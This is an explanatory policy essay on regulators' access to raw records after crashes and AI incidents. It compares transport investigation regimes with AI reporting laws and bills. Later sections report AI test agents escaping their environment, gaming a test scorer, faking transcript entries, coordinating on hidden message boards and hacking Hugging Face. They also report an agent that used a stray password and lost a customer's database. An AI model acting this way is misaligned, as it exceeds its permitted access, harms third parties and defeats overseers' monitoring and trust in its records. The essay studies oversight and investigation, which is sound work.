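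Tesla accounted for 2,308 of more than 2,600 reported crashes involving driver assistance, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*, partly because it has the largest fleet of such cars. Differences in how companies collect data can also distort comparisons. Consumer Reports cites an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to transmit crash data. It learned of one crash from social media two weeks later and of the other from investigators after a month. Manufacturers must report a crash only once they have notice of it, so those that don't look for crashes have fewer to report. Consumer Reports wants the duty to cover any company technically able to receive the data.

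### Four tests for a report

A report should name the raw records behind it. NHTSA's form already has a field for data availability, and it could also include one for a hash of each file. If Cruise had cited the 45-second video in its report, any reader with a copy could have checked the report against it. The author would also have had a reason to watch the video before describing the crash.

The report should state what it omits. A sentence such as "this report does not cover the car's movements after the first impact" would have led NHTSA to ask what those movements were. A dishonest company could still write that it had omitted nothing important, but that would be an explicit false statement, which is harder than an omission to excuse as a narrow reading of the form.

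The company should correct the report when new facts emerge or when it realises it left some out. The correction should not erase the first version, because the difference between the two may be evidence. NHTSA's online system handles this fairly well, because a company cannot edit a submitted report and each update becomes a new version.

An accountable person should sign each crash report. NHTSA's order requires a company to submit a certificate if it wants to keep information confidential, but the submission instructions do not mention a signature on the report. Quinn Emanuel thought lawyers should have been responsible for Cruise's reports. A lawyer's signature alone might not have helped, since lawyers who knew about the dragging saw the first draft. A better requirement would be for the signatory to confirm that someone who had examined the raw records had checked the narrative. This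 should add little work, since NHTSA already assumes that each report takes an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes of a lawyer's. People who fear personal liability may write as little as possible, which is another reason to make them list what they left out.

The freight developer's letter to the regulator, in which an agent "lost a remote database during maintenance", would fail these tests. A better letter would identify the transcript by its log head, explain that it leaves out the old file's contents because they include a customer's data, and be signed by someone who had confirmed the account with an engineer who had read the transcript. If the developer later learned that another agent had found the password first, it would send a dated correction and leave the original letter on file.

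## Regulators' legal rights to raw records

If Cruise had sent NHTSA only its written report, the agency would have needed a legal right to demand the video and a reason to do so.

A regulator's legal right to raw records depends on who may demand them, which records are covered, how quickly the company must produce them, whether officials can take or copy them directly, and what penalties the company faces for refusing. Transport authorities have had decades to settle these questions. Frontier AI laws deal mostly with when a developer must report an incident, and much less with the records behind the report.

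### Aviation: the state takes the recorder

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex, and member states apply it through their own laws.

The state where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. It must protect the evidence and keep the aircraft and its contents in safe custody. Its lead investigator has unrestricted control over the wreckage, including the flight recorders. An airline that owns the recorders has no say in when investigators open them.

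The aircraft's manufacturer still takes part in the investigation, because its engineers often know best what a measurement means. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the companies involved. The representatives may be present when the recorders are read and may receive copies of relevant documents. This lets the manufacturer's experts explain the data without having held it first.

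State custody protects evidence only if the state can be trusted. In January 2020 Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. Iran was entitled to lead the investigation, and it kept the recorders for about six months before French investigators downloaded their data in Paris.

If the freight company's loss had been an air accident, a public official would have exported the transcript from the developer's storage on the first morning, with the developer's engineers present to explain it. No AI law now in force provides for that. There is also a practical obstacle, because investigators can take away an aircraft's recorder, but the transcript is stored on machines that the developer is still using.

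### The NTSB and its party system

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has strong powers to gather evidence, though it cannot fine a company or order a recall. Its staff may enter the site of an accident and inspect related records and facilities, and the board can subpoena documents and witnesses. A company that ignores a subpoena faces a court order and then contempt of court. The board investigates only a small number of road crashes, which it selects in cooperation with the states.

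The board may also be unable to read a file it obtains. After a Tesla using Autopilot drove under a truck near Williston, Florida, in 2016, no commercial tool could decode the car's data, so investigators had to rely on Tesla to convert it.

The party system is meant to get this kind of help on controlled terms. The board may invite a company to join an investigation if its staff, activities or products were involved and it can supply technical experts. The board does not accept lawyers or insurers' representatives as participants. The company sees evidence as it emerges and can propose findings. In return, it agrees not to publish information from the investigation without the board's permission.

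The companies best able to explain the data are often the ones that victims will sue, which gives them a conflict of interest. *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation investigations by the research institute RAND, warned of this and recommended that the board draw more on independent experts. Using independent experts is slower and may be impossible if nobody outside the company understands the data format.

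Tesla and the board clashed over the agreement in 2018. On 23 March a Model X using Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. A week later, Tesla published some of the car's data. It said the driver had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. In April the board removed Tesla as a party for releasing information that investigators had not yet verified. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw because the board wanted it to stay silent for more than a year, and it accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety.

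The board's preliminary report in June supported its concern. The warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. The report also said the car had steered left as it approached the barrier and sped up from 62 to 71 mph in the last three seconds, neither of which Tesla had mentioned. Tesla's statement was accurate but incomplete, and a reader would naturally have concluded that the driver ignored warnings about the barrier.

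The board could still subpoena Tesla after the company lost party status, and it completed its investigation in 2020. It blamed both Autopilot's limitations and the driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The episode suggests that a party system needs compulsory powers, because without them a company that preferred publicity to cooperation could leave and withhold its data.

The board used a milder sanction against Boeing in June 2024, after a Boeing executive talked to reporters about the investigation into a panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 that January. Boeing remained a party, but the board stopped sharing information from the investigation with it and said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing.

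The Boeing case also shows that a subpoena cannot produce a record that does not exist. Investigators wanted to know who had removed and refitted the panel at the factory in September 2023. Boeing could find no paperwork for the job, and it had recorded over the security video, which it normally kept for 30 days. Some AI developers also keep transcripts for 30 days by default.

### What NHTSA can demand

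NHTSA regulates vehicle safety, so it can punish companies as well as question them. Its staff may inspect and copy a manufacturer's records. They may also inspect a crashed vehicle and impound it for up to 72 hours. In *Benavides*, that would have been ample time to copy the Autopilot computer's storage before anyone switched the computer on.

In practice the agency mostly sends letters. An information request lists numbered questions and sets a deadline, as in the 2025 inquiry into Tesla's late crash reports. A special order requires a named company to answer under oath. In July 2023 the agency used one to give Tesla about a month to explain a software setting that let some drivers use Autopilot for long periods without a prompt to hold the wheel. The agency issued the Standing General Order under the same power, but that order covers many companies and future crashes.

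When a regulator requests records by letter, the company does the searching. Tesla could have given a regulator, in good faith, the same wrong answer about the snapshot that it gave the court in *Benavides*. An agency that asks for "all data from this crash" should therefore also ask which systems the company searched, what search terms it used and whether the car had recorded a successful upload.

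### Who owns a car's data

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else needs the owner's consent or permission from a court or other authority, except for NTSB and NHTSA investigations, emergency medical care, and research that does not reveal the owner's identity.

The Act covers only the recorder, so it gives the car's owner no right to obtain telemetry from the manufacturer's servers. The few seconds of speed and braking data in the recorder belong to the owner, but the manufacturer holds the much fuller record of what the software detected. The parents of someone killed by the car own neither and would have to sue for access.

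### Britain's planned inspectors

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would give Great Britain something closer to the aviation system. The transport secretary can appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Their task is to understand and reduce risks, and the Act excludes establishing blame or liability. They will be able to enter premises, demand information and seize evidence.

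With those powers, an inspector could have gone to Cruise's office the morning after the crash and copied the 45-second video before anyone drafted a report. The Act also makes it a crime for the company responsible for a vehicle's automated driving to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured.

The inspectors' powers are still untested. The government's June 2025 timetable puts full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027.

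### The EU's powers over AI developers

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers usually have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

Article 73 also protects evidence in a way that the other reporting laws do not. The provider must investigate the incident, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Once it has told them, it can patch the system immediately. It does not have to wait for their approval, and Article 73 does not require it to keep a copy of the old version. The rule will have little effect until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

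Developers of frontier models are subject to different articles of the EU AI Act. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires from a general-purpose model's provider, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The article doesn't mention transcripts, but the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission could reasonably argue that it needs an escaped agent's transcript to judge whether the provider did so.

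Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the information it has received is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These evaluations would not show what an agent did during a past incident.

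Neither article lets officials enter a data centre and copy files. The Commission has to ask the provider for records and rely on the provider's search, much as NHTSA does. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce its requests with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying incomplete or misleading information can bring the same fine as refusing.

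The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI fills part of the gap in record-keeping. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, commit to keeping relevant information about a serious incident for at least five years. The company initially decides what is relevant, and it may have deleted some records before it recognises that an incident happened.

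The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, summarising a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) describes earlier questions from the Commission about how the two companies contain and test their models. It also reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

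The exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it fits an internal test of an unreleased model well. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion is meant for planned trials, and OpenAI had intended to keep its agents off the internet.

The exemption is harder to claim for a model that is already on sale. Arnold and Llerena say the agents that broke into Hugging Face were built on both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. If Sol was then available in the EU, OpenAI had continuing duties for it, and the Commission could ask for records of its behavior. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, which suggests that the Commission expects some risk management before release. A developer that relies on the exemption to refuse a request takes a legal risk, because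 the EU's courts have not ruled on the point.

### State laws that ask for a short report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term in the same way.

Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argue that the break-in at Hugging Face may not meet the definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The other category does not, but it covers only a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially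 increased catastrophic risk.

Each of these conditions is open to dispute. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have been using every available means to complete the task. In July, nobody outside the company could tell whether they had tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking skills, though apparently not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to establish, because the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

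They object that a developer may have to establish what happened before it knows whether the law requires a report, even though the report is supposed to help establish that. For example, the faked entries that METR later found in some of the transcripts are relevant to whether the agents deceived OpenAI, but METR could find them only because it had access to the transcripts.

The freight case would almost certainly fall outside all three laws. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and an agent that uses a stray password has not necessarily deceived its developer.

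Even a report that the laws require can be very short. It must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena list what policymakers would still want to know about the Hugging Face break-in, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect them, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. They conclude that authorities need powers to investigate, because officials often cannot know which details matter until after an incident.

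They would also make reporting less burdensome. A company could send a brief notice while it was still containing an incident, then a full account afterwards, and it could report less serious events periodically. That seems a fair exchange for a wider definition, provided the company must preserve the records in the meantime.

### Two bills in Congress

Two U.S. House bills from the summer of 2026 take nearly opposite approaches to records. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) includes a subpoena power and protects developers from having their reports used against them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes neither provision and gives officials a less direct way to get the evidence.

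Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. Under the act, the Commerce Department would decide which models and developers to cover. A developer would have seven days to report certain behaviour, including attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems. It would also have to report near misses that would have become serious without luck or someone else's actions.

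The bill exempts behaviour that a test deliberately elicited, but only if the model was not in production use and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in production. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable, because the test was not meant to produce an attack on a real company. The freight incident would probably have been reportable too if Commerce had designated the model.

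Commerce could inspect and obtain a developer's records, subpoena documents and testimony, and order the developer to produce anything it had omitted. But the records must be relevant to whether the developer complied with the reporting law, not only to why the incident happened. This limit may often make little difference, because Commerce can't judge whether a report omitted something material without seeing the transcript. However, a developer that had filed a full and accurate report could object to further demands about its training methods.

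The subpoena power also appears to apply only to developers and others with duties under the bill. In the freight case, the network provider's traffic records would be the most useful check on the transcript, but Commerce might have no power to demand them. The bill does not require a developer to keep logs either. If an ordinary deletion policy erased the transcript after 30 days, Commerce could no longer inspect it, despite having the right to.

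Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill sets a 72-hour deadline. Its list of critical safety incidents resembles the state laws' list, but it counts stolen model weights and loss of control even when no one is injured. The bill doesn't define "loss of control." An agent that escaped its test environment would seem to qualify, but the freight agent is a less clear case because it was working on the internet as intended.

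A member of the public could also report an incident, so the freight company could send its server log to the government. Officials would have to review every report from a developer, but could choose whether to review one from the public.

The bill requires as little detail in incident reports as the state laws do, though the Commerce Department could require more by regulation. It bans false statements in the reports that developers publish when they release models, but not in their incident reports. The general criminal law against falsifying records, which prosecutors used against Cruise, would still apply.

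The bill would license outside bodies to assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Officials could get raw records only through these assessors. After an incident, Commerce could order a special assessment, which would give the assessor a right to unredacted records and systems. Officials could then request the assessor's report and supporting materials, including the transcript if the assessor had used it.

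On that route, the developer could delete the transcript before the assessor asks for it. Suppose the developer reports the freight incident on day 3, Commerce orders an assessment on day 20, and the assessor asks for the transcript on day 35. The bill would require the developer and the assessor to keep supporting materials for five years after an assessment, but it would not stop the developer from deleting the transcript on day 30. Smaller frontier developers would have to report incidents but would not be subject to these assessments.

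The penalties are also incomplete. A developer that refused an assessor access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the section's list of finable violations omits the duties to keep records and to give officials unredacted materials, although the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce them. The list does include a subsection that imposes no duty on developers and only lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports. This looks like a drafting error that Congress could easily correct.

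The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers, displacing those in California, New York and Illinois. General state laws would remain in force, so state attorneys general could presumably still issue ordinary subpoenas, as Alabama's attorney general did to OpenAI. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, those subpoenas might be a more direct way to get a transcript than anything in the new law.

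Neither bill is close to becoming law. The AI Incident Reporting Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, and the FRONTIER Act was referred to that committee and the science committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's tracking pages (*AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026; *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted it taken up in committee in September and language added on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). No vote by the full House on either incident-reporting bill has been reported.

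### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who may demand records | Which records | How quickly | Can officials take or copy them? | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 | The state's lead investigator | Recorders, wreckage and other relevant material | At once | Yes, the state has custody | Depends on national law |
| NTSB | The board | Anything relevant to the accident | By the date in the subpoena | Yes, through inspection | Court order, then contempt |
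| NHTSA | The agency | Records related to vehicle safety law | By a set date, often weeks away | Yes, and it can impound a car for 72 hours | Up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million |
| UK inspectors (planned) | Inspectors | Evidence about an automated-vehicle incident | When the inspector asks | Yes, including seizure | Criminal penalties |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission | Information needed to check compliance, and access to the model | By a date the Commission sets | No, but it can test the model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
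| California and New York laws | State agencies | A short report only | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | No | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department and Attorney General | An assessor's report and supporting materials | On request | No | Court order, with no specified fine |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Commerce Department | Records relevant to compliance with the reporting duty | By a date Commerce sets | Yes, through inspection | Up to $2 million a day |

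The transport authorities can all obtain evidence without relying entirely on a company's own search. The AI Incident Reporting Act is the only AI regime that would allow this, and it is still a bill. Larger fines would not fully make up for this, because a fine for withholding a transcript deters a company only if someone is likely to discover that the transcript exists.

### Secrecy, privacy and searches

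A developer's strongest commercial objection to sharing transcripts is that they can reveal how it trains and tests its models. That is a good reason to restrict what an agency publishes, but a weaker reason to keep the agency from reading the transcripts. It is already a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority. The AI Incident Reporting Act would exempt submitted information from public-records laws. The FRONTIER Act's exemption covers assessments and their supporting materials but not incident reports, so a developer would have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information to protect those reports.

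Leaks and theft are a more serious concern than lawful publication. Transcripts of hacking tests may contain working attacks, and an agency that collected them from several developers would be an attractive target. Officials could read the most dangerous material at the developer's premises and take away only a hash and a list of relevant entries. The developer would still hold the only full copy, so this arrangement would need a preservation order with real penalties.

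Privacy is a bigger obstacle when the transcript contains a customer's data. The freight agent was working for a customer who might reasonably object to a government reading its files. US law generally requires the government to get a warrant before obtaining the contents of stored private messages from a communications provider. It is unsettled how far that protection extends to people's conversations with an AI system, and a general power to subpoena "records" might not cover them.

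The US Constitution also restricts surprise inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. The law gave hotel owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing. The court recognised an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but AI development would be hard to fit among them.

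Evidence may disappear during review. A law could require the developer to freeze its records as soon as it receives a demand, but let it contest access afterwards. Freezing a transcript reveals nothing to the government and costs very little. Neither bill requires this.

### The right to silence

Unlike a person, a company in the United States has no right to refuse to incriminate itself. The Supreme Court also held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that people who keep a company's records must hand them over even if the records incriminate them. The freight developer therefore could not withhold the transcript on this ground, though an engineer who dismissed the alarm at 02:30 could still refuse to explain why.

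European law also treats records differently from answers. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors compelled Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, to answer questions, and prosecutors used the answers at his trial. The European Court of Human Rights held that this made the trial unfair, but said that the right to silence does not extend to material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant.

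A transcript is clearly that kind of material, since the system recorded it before anyone suspected a crime. A written explanation that the law forces an engineer to give is closer to Saunders's answers. Officials can compel raw records without weakening a later prosecution, which is another practical reason to base an investigation on them.

### Why safety investigators work apart from prosecutors

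Safety investigators need people to admit mistakes, and people are less likely to do so if a prosecutor will read their answers. Annex 13 therefore requires safety investigations to be separate from proceedings to assign blame. It also restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements outside safety investigations, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

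US law applies the same idea to the NTSB's conclusions. Litigants in a lawsuit for damages can use the factual reports of the board's investigators as evidence, but not the board's accident report, which contains its analysis and finding of probable cause. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, decides that an accident may have been an intentional crime, the board hands the lead in the investigation to the FBI.

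The separation protects candour without hiding the underlying facts, but it depends on an investigator with its own legal standing. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to study major computer intrusions, had no subpoena power, though it still achieved something by asking questions. In its 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board said the company had published a likely cause it had not established, and had corrected the statement only after the board asked about it repeatedly. But the board existed under an executive order, not an act of Congress, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating another intrusion.

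The AI Incident Reporting Act borrows from the safety model. It would bar anyone from using a developer's report, or material created solely to prepare it, in a civil or criminal case against that developer. Governments also could not use the submitted information to regulate the developer or punish it for the underlying incident, but they could still establish liability with information they had obtained independently.

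If the freight company sued, it could not obtain the developer's report to Commerce or drafts written only for that report. It could still seek the transcript, because the developer's system created it during the run. It could probably also seek an internal analysis that engineers wrote partly to fix the fault, since reporting was not its only purpose. The developer's lawyers would have an incentive to label as much as possible "prepared for the Commerce report", and judges would have to decide whether each label was accurate.

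Shielding an incident report from use as evidence does a victim little harm if the raw records survive and a court can order their disclosure. If the developer has deleted them, the report may be the best remaining evidence, and the victim could not use it. The case for shielding reports is therefore much stronger when the law also requires the developer to preserve the records behind them.

As drafted, the shield might even protect a developer that files a false report. Officials could use the report to enforce the bill's own requirements, which could lead to civil penalties, but they otherwise could not use it in a criminal case against the developer. Prosecutors could not easily have charged Cruise with falsifying a record if the law had barred them from showing that record to a court. The federal law that compels witnesses to testify under immunity has an explicit exception for perjury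 and false statements, and Congress could add a similar one to this bill.

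## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 and what outsiders could check

Outsiders learned how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly from records that the two companies chose to share. No AI law in force let an official go to OpenAI and copy the transcripts.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible, and from 8 July agents that were stuck left messages for each other on an internal server. Many looked for ways to fool the software that scored the test. Some reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. METR counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and about 700 in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an unreleased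 research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Hugging Face found the attack first

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. It suspected an autonomous AI agent, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), but it did not know whose. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data.

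OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face incident while following up an alert about something else. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, staff looking into the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

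Hugging Face was in much the same position as the freight company: it had good records of the intruder but could not identify it. OpenAI had transcripts of the attack but had not linked them to the intrusion at Hugging Face. The identification is convincing because the matching details came from two companies with different interests. If Hugging Face had kept no logs, OpenAI might still have found the credentials, but nobody outside OpenAI would have known to ask about them.

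OpenAI had also seen earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after another alert, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline and preserved its storage, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It now accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Staff had looked at the evidence in June but misjudged what it meant.

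By the end of July, there was a detailed account of the attack that OpenAI had not written. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the technical findings that Hugging Face published on 29 July, which included lines of code and evidence from its own systems. A letter from Iowa's attorney general and 14 other state attorneys general (Bird, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 separate actions by the attackers. Outsiders could check anything OpenAI later wrote about the attack itself against Hugging Face's findings.

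### Six days on OpenAI's premises

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but made three visits totalling six days.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, what reasons they gave, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resembled a general list that METR had recently published.

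OpenAI also set the period, which ran from 26 June, when it says a model first gained administrator access to the internal server, to 13 July, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. These dates left out the message boards agents had been using since May and the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the company's own investigation.

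The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning text, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but several times OpenAI gave them more data when they asked.

They also could not question the research model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just escaped its test environment, but it meant outsiders could not rerun the model to see whether it would behave the same way again or would have gone further.

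METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning text. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed the exact lengths of the transcripts and some details of how the main model was trained. METR warns that it may have rounded the figures in one graph in a way it deliberately does not describe.

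According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is an improvement on NHTSA's public crash narratives, where readers learn only that something is missing. Here, outsiders who had read the removed material vouched that it did not matter much. But they also had reasons to be tactful. METR writes that it knew a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

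### How more transcripts changed the findings

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI added about 200 more at their request and supplied the full set of message-board entries late on the last day of the first visit. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were.

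On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to continue with what they had if the report explained the limits of that data. OpenAI chose the second option, which was quicker. During the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had found the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address.

The investigators used the message board to test that selection. If the transcripts were nearly complete, most messages on the board should be traceable to one of them. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of the 15. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and traced six. It also ran a larger test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts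 held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

OpenAI deserves credit for running a test that discredited its own selection of transcripts, and for inviting the investigators back because of the result. For the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them also in the earlier set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board during the test. The investigators drew another 100 messages and identified the author of 99. If the transcripts had covered only 95 per cent of the messages' authors, the chance of identifying at least 99 would have been about 4 per cent.

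| Visit | Transcripts | Board entries | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Little with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | How agents reasoned about ethics, but not how well they coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | How the joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some records |

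The entry on falsified records is the most important. An earlier search for deception had missed these records, and the investigators identified them only during the third visit. If they had published after the second visit, their report would probably have overstated how reliable the transcripts were.

The larger set also let them trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read and acted on it. With only 30 per cent of the activity, most of those traces would have been incomplete. Selecting activity by searching for the known steps of an attack is also likely to confirm what the searcher already believes. The wider search included agents that had never interacted with Hugging Face but had worked on the same effort to cheat the test.

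This comparison used two records of the same events, both supplied by OpenAI. It would expose an accidental gap in either record, but not an agent whose transcript and messages were both missing. It also provides little information about agents that never used the main board. The investigators found that some had exchanged files elsewhere, including through Hugging Face itself, though apparently not many.

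### What the investigators had to take on trust

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign otherwise, but they describe no log head or outside copy from July that would have let them check.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in a website's reply, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates are good enough to establish which day a project began, but a dispute over minutes would need more precise times.

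Most of the transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity. Some ended early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the relevant message-board activity. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the logs. The question is fair, but resets and early cut-offs are not evidence that anyone deleted logs.

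In the early hours of 12 July, many of the agents, including all the known leaders of the attack, stopped at once, and the investigators do not know why. OpenAI might have ended the runs, or the runs might have reached a limit or failed for a technical reason. The cause would show whether anyone at OpenAI intervened, knowingly or not, while the attack was under way. OpenAI's records of when its systems start and stop a test could probably settle the question.

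OpenAI copied the message-board data on 20 July, a day after agents had gained wide control over the system that stored them, so an agent could have altered old messages before the copy was made. The investigators think this is unlikely because they saw several attempts to edit or delete messages, all of which failed, but their transcripts stopped before 19 July.

Agents faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently to deceive the test's automated scorer rather than people.

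Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, even though about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

The investigators caught the model in several mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early graph and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had written an innocent-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh. They found no instance of deliberate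 lying by the model but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

Using another company's model would have removed the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. A better solution might have been to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a computer at OpenAI's offices. It would have been less capable, but the investigators could have used it to check a sample of the conclusions.

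### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. It covers a longer period, from agents' misuse of the internal server in the spring to the response in late July. Forlini points out that it omits the prompt given to the agents and the messages they wrote to one another, some of which OpenAI had already shown at a security conference. OpenAI's report is also less technical than Hugging Face's.

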